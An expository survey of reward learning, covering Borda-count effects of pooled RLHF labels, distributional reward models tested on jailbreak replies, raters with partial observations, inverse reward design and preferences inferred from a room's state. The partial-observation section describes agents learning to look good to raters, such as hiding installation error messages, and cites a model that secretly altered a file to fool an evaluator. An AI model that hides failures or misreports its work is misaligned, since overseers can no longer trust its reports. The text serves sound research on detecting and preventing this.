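With more than two options, the learned ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option:

Borda(a) = average over the other options b of P(a preferred to b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores rank the options in exactly this order, provided that the learner has unlimited labels, sees every pair equally often and can give each option any score. The reason is that the best-fitting scores u must predict the right number of wins for each option:

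Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

Both sums run over the other options b. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

With a third reply, C, in the example, the 60% rank the replies A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its count is 0.7. C's count is 0.2. The learner now scores B about 0.3 higher than A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Whether A or B scores higher therefore depends on which other replies the developers included in the comparisons.

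In this example, the Borda count happens to agree with the average if the 40% feel strongly. But the ranking would be the same if the 60% felt strongly instead. Then both the majority and the average would favour A, but the learner would still choose B.

Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the 60% falsely labelled C as better than B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise only to 0.5, so A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of strategic labelling, along with the loss of rare but important preferences, among the known weaknesses of Borda voting that RLHF can be expected to inherit.

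Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the second weakness with a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If the developers train the chatbot on pooled labels, it will mention the grant less often. Most users will be slightly better off, but students who need the grant may not find out how to pay for college.

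Pooling isn't always harmful. If differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every option, the learned ranking generally matches the average. The Borda count also has some appeal for settling disagreements, because it uses ranks instead of the strength of each rater's feelings, which keeps a few people with extreme preferences from dominating. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the Borda count tends to select a compromise that no group strongly opposes over a reply with a narrow majority, as it did with B. A developer might reasonably want that, but should choose it deliberately rather than get it as a by-product of a formula meant to model one person's errors.

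### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the distribution is a bell curve with centre μ and spread s, and the predicted preference is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores.

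The spread can be learned because hidden context leaves a pattern in the labels. In the example with three replies, A wins 60% of the time against both B and C, although B always beats C. No single score for A would produce this pattern, because A should then win more often against C, the weaker reply. Giving A a wide spread of scores would nearly produce it.

They tested the method on chatbot preference data that Anthropic had collected under two different instructions. Half of the labels marked the more helpful and honest reply, and the other half marked the less harmful one. When a learner trains on all the labels together, the instruction behind each one is hidden context.

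They then gave the learned reward functions pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe reply and a harmful one. They also checked how often the reward functions agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Method | Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
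|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single scores | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single scores | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curves | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curves, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rate each reply by a score near the bottom of its distribution, which it would fall below only 1% of the time. A reply that is helpful but harmful has a wide distribution, so this rule lowers its rating. With the list of scores, the rule reduced the rate of choosing harmful replies from 25.1% under standard learning to 13.4%, while agreement on helpfulness fell by 2 percentage points.

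The improvement came from the cautious rule. Without it, both distributional methods ranked the harmful reply first more often than standard learning did. The rule suits this dataset because most people would want harmlessness to take priority when the two instructions conflict. It is harder to justify when groups of people have different tastes, because it would penalise any reply that one group disliked. The experiment tested only the reward functions and didn't train a chatbot on them.

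The method was more clearly successful at detecting the presence of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between replies rather than from hidden context. In the version that used bell curves, the share was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture. In the version that used lists of scores, the shares were 63%, 53% and 41%. The figures are comparable only within one version of the method. A developer could therefore notice that a dataset mixes different standards without knowing which standard produced each label.

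### Keeping track of who gave each label

Developers can reveal some hidden context by recording who gave each label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common approach of giving each rater their own sensitivity β. This allows for some raters being more careful than others, but not for raters wanting opposite things. In the first example, no positive β explains why someone who values A more always picks B. To represent that disagreement, the learner needs a different reward function for each rater or group, and someone then has to decide how to combine them.

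*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes typical RLHF as fitting one reward function to pooled judgements, despite evidence such as the PRISM study, which found that the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries were subjective and depended on context.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic problem: some raters may have no preference between two replies and choose one only because the task requires it. If they choose at random, their labels add noise, but if they all tend to choose the longer reply, for example, the learner will treat that tendency as a preference.

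### Raters who see only part of what happened

In an early experiment, developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from video. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the raters believed it was holding the ball and rewarded it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to show how a rater who wants the right behaviour can still reward the wrong one.

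Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already analysed the problem mathematically. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o), which is a probability for each trajectory s that might have produced it. The rater then judges the observation by the expected return under that belief:

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

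G(s) is the true return of trajectory s. The rater compares observations using the Bradley–Terry formula with G_obs in place of G. A learner that assumes the rater saw everything will infer G_obs, up to a constant, and train the agent to look good to the rater.

Sometimes the rater thinks a trajectory is better than it is, and sometimes worse. Let E⁺ be a policy's average overestimation and E⁻ its average underestimation. If J is the policy's true expected return and J_obs is how good it looks to the rater on average, then

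J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The two failures are ways to increase J_obs without increasing J. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than a reference policy and causes more overestimation. In overjustification, a policy causes less underestimation than the reference policy but has a lower true return, because it wastes effort on looking good. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

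Suppose that what an observer sees depends only on what happened, without any randomness, and that training produces a policy that looks best but isn't. Compare it with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The trained policy has a lower J but a higher J_obs, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Lang and colleagues prove that it must therefore have a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

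### An installation with the errors hidden

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then a program called CUDA. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that hides error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure loses 1 more point.

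The rater sees only a log file. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA and hidden the failure, for a return of −5. If the rater considers both equally likely, the expected return is −2. A visible failure has a return of −4, so hiding the failure makes the agent's behavior look 2 points better when it is actually 1 point worse.

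The table gives the expected returns for two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when they see such a log.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent return | True return (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
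| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try CUDA and show any errors, but it learns in training to hide them, which is deceptive inflation. The rater could prevent this by being more suspicious. With these rewards, hiding errors stops looking better once the rater's suspicion is above 5/6.

In the second case, the rater is that suspicious and the CUDA installation will probably fail. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the rater would take the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt the CUDA installation anyway to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. If the rater were less suspicious, the agent would hide errors instead, so no level of suspicion produces the right policy here.

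These are small constructed examples, but language models have shown similar behaviour. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a model secretly altered a file so that a simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. They also cite work by Wen and colleagues in which models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check answers and programs properly, so those people overestimated the quality of the work. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow as tasks become more complex, because checking everything an agent did takes more resources and evaluators have to rely on partial evidence.

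### What a correct model of the rater restores

If the learner knows the rater's beliefs, it can look for a return function that, combined with those beliefs, explains the rater's labels. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of their installation examples. Standard learning led to the wrong policy in all four, while learning that used the rater's actual beliefs led to the right policy in three.

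In the version where it failed (the first case in the table), the agent still learned to hide errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid errors, so the labels depend only on the average of the two returns, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. If the rater considers both equally likely, a reward of 10 for each kind of success fits the labels as well as a reward of 20 for success with errors hidden and 0 for success without hiding them. Under the second pair of rewards, the agent should hide errors.

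In general, two return functions are indistinguishable if they differ only by a constant and a function whose expected value is zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of these zero-expectation functions the ambiguity. One of the three successful versions also had ambiguity, and they attribute that version's success to luck. They construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the labels lead to worse behaviour than trying to look good. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

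The ambiguity is a case of partial identifiability. The rater can't resolve it, because nobody can express a preference between things that look identical. The developers would have to show the rater something else, such as a full record of a few installations.

### Beliefs about features

A belief over every possible trajectory is too complicated for a real person to hold or for a researcher to write down. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people judge behaviour by features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. The return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person values that feature. The person's rating is calculated the same way, but with the strengths they believe are present.

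Suppose a rater gives 1 point to a valid program without noticing that it has a vulnerability. If the rater never notices vulnerabilities, the ratings contain no information about how much the rater dislikes them. A learner could infer that vulnerabilities are good without contradicting any rating.

Suppose the rater notices a vulnerability in another valid program and gives it −9. The learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 to the rater. If it also knows that the rater missed the vulnerability in the first program, it can correct that program's score from 1 to −9. In this model, the rater only needs to notice some vulnerabilities, as long as the learner knows which ones the rater missed.

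Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a broader model of the rater instead of the exact one, as long as the broader model can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. The broader model may leave more ambiguity, but if it leaves none, the learner will recover the correct returns.

They suggest building such a model by using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features. One version of the AI model would process what the rater saw and imitate the rater's understanding, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or because it is an earlier, less capable version. The learner would use the ratings to fit values to this version's representations, then apply those values to a capable version's representations of what actually happened.

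They haven't tested this method and call the imitation step its most speculative part. If the imitating model detects a vulnerability that the rater missed, the learner will infer that the rater doesn't mind vulnerabilities. The method therefore replaces the assumption that raters see everything with the assumption that an AI model shares their blind spots.

### Raters who misunderstand how the world works

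A rater who sees everything can still mispredict the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this misprediction from partial observation and studies how a chatbot's answers affect the decisions users make after the conversation.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such beliefs change people's feedback. In a randomised trial, 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University, helped plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the results.

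Participants first saw the ground as either dry grass or ice. The researchers then told them, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. After rating how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge, participants gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that interrupted the elf and forced it to replan. The researchers measured whether each person's feedback was closer to the best routes for stable ground or to those for slippery ground.

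People told that the ground was stable rated slipping as less likely, by 1.33 standard deviations if they had seen grass and 0.92 if they had seen ice. Their feedback also moved towards the routes for stable ground. The change in belief accounted for an estimated 0.59 standard deviations of this shift with grass (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 with ice (0.15 to 0.55). The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections, for instance, may not avoid the problem.

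A learner with a correct model of the stable ground would misinterpret this feedback. In the researchers' maps, the elf lost 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, it had a one-in-three chance of slipping from a tile beside a hole, so someone who believed the warning had good reason to take a detour of four extra steps. Because the learner's model includes no risk of slipping, it would infer that people dislike the edge tiles themselves, by at least 4 points in total. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return wouldn't correct this mistake. It allows for false beliefs about what happens after a segment ends, but here the imagined slip happens within the segment.

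The random assignment is good evidence that the instructions changed people's feedback, but the evidence that they did so by changing beliefs about slipping is weaker. The instructions shifted feedback by a further 0.48 standard deviations with grass and 0.66 with ice that the slip ratings didn't explain. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, or a single question may have measured their beliefs poorly. Shaheen and colleagues also made the two instructions very different, so subtler misunderstandings may have smaller effects. They didn't train a learner on the feedback to see how wrong its reward function would be.

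## A hand-written reward function and an undisturbed room as evidence

An engineer who writes a reward function by hand can go wrong in much the same way as raters who misunderstand the ground, because she writes it for the places she has in mind and the robot may end up somewhere else. A robot that maximises her function as written relies on the linking assumption that this function is r*, even though she has given it a reward function directly.

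### A reward function written without lava in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt paths. Later the robot comes across lava, which she never thought about. Her reward function has no sensible value for lava, so the robot may drive through it.

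They propose a different assumption, which is that the engineer probably wrote a function that makes the robot behave well, by her true standards, in the environment where she tested it. Let r̃ be the written function and π(r̃) the policy that the robot follows in the test environment when it plans with r̃. As before, J(π, r*) is the expected return of a policy under the true reward. Then

P(r̃ | r*) = exp(β · J(π(r̃), r*)) / Σ exp(β · J(π(r̃′), r*)),

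where the sum runs over every function r̃′ that she could have written, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions.

In this example, J adds up the true reward of each terrain multiplied by the expected number of steps on it. No policy can step on lava in an environment without any, so the true reward of lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The likelihood is therefore the same whether lava is worth −100 or +100, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change unless its prior links lava to grass or dirt.

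The assumption also leaves the robot uncertain about the true values of the numbers that the designer did think about. Suppose the designer of the drinks robot writes a rug penalty of 2 after testing it in the first room, where the way round takes six steps. Any penalty above 1 would have sent the robot round the rug, so even if she is a very reliable designer, the robot can infer only that the true penalty is at least 1. It would have learned the same from watching her walk round the rug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this resemblance to simplify the computation. In one of their two approximations, they act as if the robot had seen β demonstrations of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the test environment, and then apply inverse reinforcement learning.

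This discards useful information if the designer chose the penalty of 2 with care. In the room where the way round takes ten steps, a literal robot would then be correct to cross the rug. A robot that has learned only that the penalty is at least 1 can't determine whether to cross, because going round would be better if the penalty were above 3.

### What kept the robot out of the lava

A robot that is unsure whether lava is harmful may still walk across it. If it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 per step, the expected reward is 0, and a robot that maximises expected return will treat lava like any harmless floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of reward functions from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. This worked best when the robot assumed the worst separately at each step, and when it measured rewards relative to the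 average terrain it had met in training. The second choice made it favour familiar ground. The same caution would also keep it away from unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but nobody had tested its written reward for lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements of each cell, and the typical values of these measurements depended on the terrain. The simulated designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and fitted a reward formula to 1,000 examples of those terrains. None of the examples were lava, so the formula gave lava an arbitrary score.

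The robot that treated the written function as evidence entered lava less often than the literal robot. Both did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A literal robot could drive into lava if its reward relied on the second sensor, while the robot that treated the function as evidence headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

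These experiments had no human designers, and the unfamiliar terrain was always harmful, so caution was bound to help. They show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but those assumptions require the robot to know a lot about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes the robot knows the function the designer wrote, the set of functions she could have written, and the model of how a robot behaves when given each of them. The robot also has to know where she tested the function she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the robot's prior must include something close to the true reward, and that their model doesn't allow for designers who consistently err in the same direction.

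A mistake about the test environment could be dangerous. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the engineer tested it on a map where the shortest route crossed lava. It would reason that she must have watched it drive through and left the reward function alone, so lava is probably harmless. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) reduces reliance on old tests by having the system propose new environments to the engineer and treat each reward function she writes for them as a further observation. A map with lava would give her a reason to specify a reward for crossing it.

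### An intact vase

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer rewards from the state of a room when a robot first arrives. Unlike the engineer's reward function, the room was not arranged to tell the robot anything. In their main example, a resident asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest path.

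The vase is intact. In a showroom where nobody has ever walked, that would reveal nothing about anyone's wishes. But if someone has been walking about the room for weeks, they have probably been taking care not to break it. The linking assumption is that a Boltzmann-rational person has been acting in the room for T steps. Let s₀ be the state in which the robot finds the room. Its probability under a reward function r is

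P(s₀ | r) = Σ P(τ | r),

where the sum runs over every possible past τ, meaning every trajectory of T steps that ends in s₀. Each past counts for as much as a person with that reward function would have been likely to produce it.

Suppose there are two equally short ways across the room, and one of them goes through the vase. A resident who doesn't care about the vase picks a way at random, so the vase survives T crossings with probability (½)^T. A resident who cares always takes the other way, so it always survives. With even prior odds, if the vase is intact after T crossings, the probability that the resident cares is 1/(1 + (½)^T). That is 0.5 before any crossings, 0.67 after one, 0.97 after five and 0.999 after ten. If the vase stood in a corner, away from both routes, it would survive whether or not the resident cared, and the probability would stay at 0.5.

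In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain the idea in terms of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes effort, so an intact vase is likely only under reward functions that favour intact vases. A vase gathers dust under almost any reward function, so the dust is little evidence of what the resident wants.

### What the room revealed

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where the reward function given to the robot usually left something out. They added the reward inferred from the room to the given one, with a tuned weight, and compared the result with simpler ways of avoiding damage, including a penalty for any change to the room and a penalty for making situations harder to reach. For example, breaking a vase makes every situation with an intact vase harder to reach.

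| Task | Given reward only | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | Reward inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train in the room | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a battery-powered train running, when told to | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
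| Keep the train running without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Spare a vase far from the resident's usual route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with the penalty for changes immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple task, the robot knew that the basket had once been empty and saw two apples in it, so it inferred that the resident wanted apples picked. In the battery task, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was still running. The robot correctly inferred that the resident wanted the train to run, but also that the resident disliked batteries, because the state of the room was consistent with both explanations.

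The last row is the example above of the vase in the corner. Shah and colleagues gave the robot the resident's starting point, and no sensible route from there went near the vase. When they withheld the starting point, the robot did not break the vase, because it considered some starting points from which the resident would have walked past the vase.

What the robot learns depends heavily on the assumed duration T. If T is too short, the robot learns little, because one or two steps are consistent with many purposes. If T is too long, the robot correctly becomes more confident that the resident wants the vase intact, but it also concludes that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't care much about apples. In the battery task, a duration of 100 fits only if the resident waited until the 98th step to replace the battery, and hardly any reward function explains that. In these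 tests, a robot with the wrong T did, at worst, about as well as one using only the given reward. A wrong T could do harm elsewhere. In the two-route example, a robot that assumed ten crossings in a newly furnished room would be 99.9% sure of a preference for which it had no evidence.

The robot was also given an exact model of its small world and a hand-written list of the features that might matter. Even so, the method would miss preferences that people have done nothing to satisfy. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but didn't put there. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that a robot in a messy room won't infer that the resident wants the room tidy, so its inferred reward may conflict with a request to clean up.

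### A template for linking assumptions

Jeon and colleagues treat both a written reward function and an intact vase as choices. Their template, reward-rational choice, extends their reading of the off switch to other evidence. A researcher specifies the options and what each one stands for, and assumes that the person picks among them Boltzmann-rationally.

The value of an option c is r(ψ(c)), where the grounding ψ maps options to trajectories. If an option stands for several trajectories, its value is their average reward.

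| Evidence | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent to pass through the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or finishing the planned trajectory |
| Written reward function | Every function the designer could have written | What the robot would do with it in the test environment |
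| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The pasts that would have led to that state |

The formula for a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model. A correction needs more interpretation. When someone pushes a robot arm at one moment, the grounding bends the whole trajectory smoothly between its fixed start and end. The learner therefore treats the push as a judgement about the arm's positions at other moments too. The push can be interpreted more simply as a comparison between the original trajectory and the improved one. This interpretation rules out fewer reward functions because it doesn't assume that the person considered and rejected every other push.

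The off switch also has more than one plausible reading. Under the template, someone who presses it prefers a robot that stands still to one that finishes what it was doing, so the press concerns the future. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead assume that people stop a robot when its past mistakes have piled up. The probability of a stop at step t, if none has happened yet, is

1 − exp(−λ · (accumulated regret up to t)),

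where λ measures how impatient the person is and older mistakes may count for less. Suppose each step away from the desk adds 2 points of regret, λ is 0.05 and all mistakes count equally. The chance of a stop is about 10% after one such step and 63% after ten. Now suppose the drinks robot has taken ten steps away from the desk, finally turns towards it, and the owner presses the switch. Under the template, the learner infers that the owner would rather have the robot stand still than reach the desk. Under the model of accumulated regret, it infers that she disliked the wandering.

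Some evidence fits the template only after changes. Shah and colleagues sum the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced the room. Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of those pasts and then compare the room with other possible rooms. The two formulas generally give different answers.

### What a push reveals when there was also a switch

People who can give several types of feedback also choose which type to give. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and treat it as further evidence about the reward.

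Suppose the drinks robot is about to cross the rug in the first room. The learner doesn't know the reward g for reaching the desk or the rug penalty p. The owner can push the robot onto the route around the rug, for a return of g − 6, switch it off, for a return of 0, or let it carry on, for a return of g − 4 − 2p.

She pushes it rather than letting it carry on. From that comparison alone, the learner can infer that g − 6 ≥ g − 4 − 2p, so p is at least 1. The reward for reaching the desk, g, cancels, as it did when the learner watched her walk. But if the learner also considers that she could have used the switch, then g − 6 ≥ 0, so reaching the desk must be worth at least 6 points.

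Jeon and colleagues model this choice by applying the same Boltzmann formula to the types of feedback, with a separate sensitivity β₀. They tested it in a grid world with a goal and some lava, where simulated people could correct the robot or switch it off. When every possible correction led through lava, a learner that accounted for the meta-choice became surer that lava was bad. When people corrected the robot instead of switching it off, the learner became surer that the goal mattered. It also had lower regret in new environments, especially when the simulated people chose carefully between the types.

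The extra inference can be badly wrong. Suppose reaching the desk is really worth 10 points and each step on a new, delicate rug has a penalty of 4. Pushing the robot round the rug would give a return of 4, stopping it 0, and letting it carry on −2. The owner would do best to push, but the robot is heavy and the switch is close, so she presses the switch. A learner that considers only the switch correctly infers that the return from carrying on is at most 0. A learner that assumes she weighed up both types of correction also infers that g, the value of reaching the desk, is at most 6 when it is really 10, and so underestimates how much she wants the drink.

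In simulations averaged over 50 random reward functions, Jeon and colleagues found that the damage was greatest when people picked a type of feedback at random and the learner assumed they had chosen it for a reason. When people chose with at least moderate care, a wrong β₀ made little difference. They suggest dropping the assumption for people who seem bad at choosing between types, but the learner needs other evidence of what those people wanted to notice that they choose badly.

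### Combining types of feedback

A learner can multiply the likelihoods of independent pieces of feedback, even when they are of different types. Jeon and colleagues did a version of this for a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficient movement against its distance from a person and a table. A hand-written reward function that worked in two training environments ruled out many of the 1,371 initial candidates, but some of the rest produced bad movements in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison were added, every remaining candidate produced the right movement in all four environments.

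Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tried this on a larger scale in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, learned a reward function from each type, and averaged the results. The average did as well as the best single type for a simulated running robot, but no better than a typical single type for a walking one. They treated a demonstration as a preference for the demonstrated behaviour over random behaviour, because this gave better results than comparing it with other imperfect attempts. That may be a good engineering decision, but it doesn't show which alternatives a human demonstrator has in mind.

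Averaging separate reward functions also mixes numbers on different scales. Baur and colleagues avoid this by giving each type of feedback its own likelihood and inferring one reward function from all of it. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly optimal, their method scored between 95 and 100 in three grid worlds, compared with 47 to 94 for averaging. Using more types of feedback wasn't always better, as demonstrations alone scored 116 in a simulated moon landing and all four types together scored 94. In the grid worlds, one informative type often beat a mixture with the same total amount of feedback. All of this feedback was simulated too. Assuming the wrong noise level for demonstrations did more damage than similar errors for the other types.

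*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the template to perfectly rational people, so each piece of feedback becomes one or more inequalities between trajectories. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow the feasible set most, because each one ranks a trajectory above many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow it most, because they can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration only ranks one trajectory above others from the same starting point. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulations, where demonstrations were the best feedback to request first and comparisons were better for final adjustments.

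Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback of every type in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if another environment allows trajectories that differ in ways the first one doesn't. In the lava example, no number of comparisons, corrections or demonstrations on maps of grass and dirt can reveal the reward for lava. In their experiments, a simulated teacher who knew the true reward chose both the environments and the feedback. The learned rewards led to zero regret in ten unseen grid worlds, while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments left substantial regret.

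### What the template leaves open

Researchers can use the template to write down a linking assumption, but not to show that the assumption is true. Setting β to 1, infinity, 0 or minus infinity is enough to describe all four people in the tea-and-coffee table. Swapping the labels on the drinks machine changes ψ instead. The formula is the same and the person picks tea in each case, so the researcher still has to decide which version describes the person.

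Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand, and they don't claim that the template fits every type of feedback. In a later dissertation, Milli considers recommender systems. People click, like, share and reply for many reasons, so modelling each action as a rational choice would be hard to defend. Milli instead makes one strong assumption, that someone who chooses "don't show me this" doesn't value the item. The method then uses data from millions of Twitter users to estimate how all the other actions relate to what people value.

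## Attempts to learn the assumption instead of supplying it

Milli's method for recommender systems still needs one link supplied by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out using behaviour alone to learn how people choose, so any method that succeeds must also use other information or assumptions.

### Learning how a person plans

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that a learner that treats mistakes as noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Nobody can list every such bias in advance, so they tried to learn the planner, using a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy.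 Training adjusts either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network's policies match the person's.

They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the reversed reward −r*, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the learner is given the person's true reward in 7,000 tasks, trains a planner network on those, and infers the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, it is given no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the planner network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies.

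The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds. One was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident that its moves would work, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions Boltzmann-rationally. The table shows the return from planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible return.

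| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 87 | 86 |
| Network adjusted without that start | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 96 | 48 |

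Both ways of learning the planner did better overall than either fixed assumption did with the same kind of network. But a network only approximates planning. The exact planner in the last row beat the learned planners on all six noise-free demonstrators, even though it had the wrong model of five of them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation hurts performance more than learning the planner helps. Learning looks better in the noisy column, where the exact planner did badly, although an exact planner that allowed for noise might have done as well as the learned ones.

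The fifth row illustrates the theorem experimentally. Joint training without the near-optimal start recovered almost none of the reward, yet it predicted behaviour best, so choosing a version by its predictions would have meant choosing the wrong one. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, this version predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal.

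All of this was done in simulation, with thousands of complete policies to learn from. Shah and colleagues also call the assumption of one planner across tasks very strong, because people use different rules of thumb for different activities. The student who is too optimistic about writing may be a cautious driver. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether anyone can identify a user's bias from behaviour at all.

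### Going straight from behaviour to reward

A learner that has known rewards to train on may not need a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The training data cover many tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a sample of situations labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses a task's recordings into a short list of numbers, and another part uses that list to predict the reward in a given situation. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions.

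They prove that, as the training data grow, the predicted reward approaches the average of r* over everything the person might want, weighted by how probable each possibility is given the recordings. A policy that is optimal for this average has the highest expected return achievable from those recordings. The proof requires that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, that the labelled situations cover everywhere the robot might go, and that the new recordings come from the same distribution as the training recordings.

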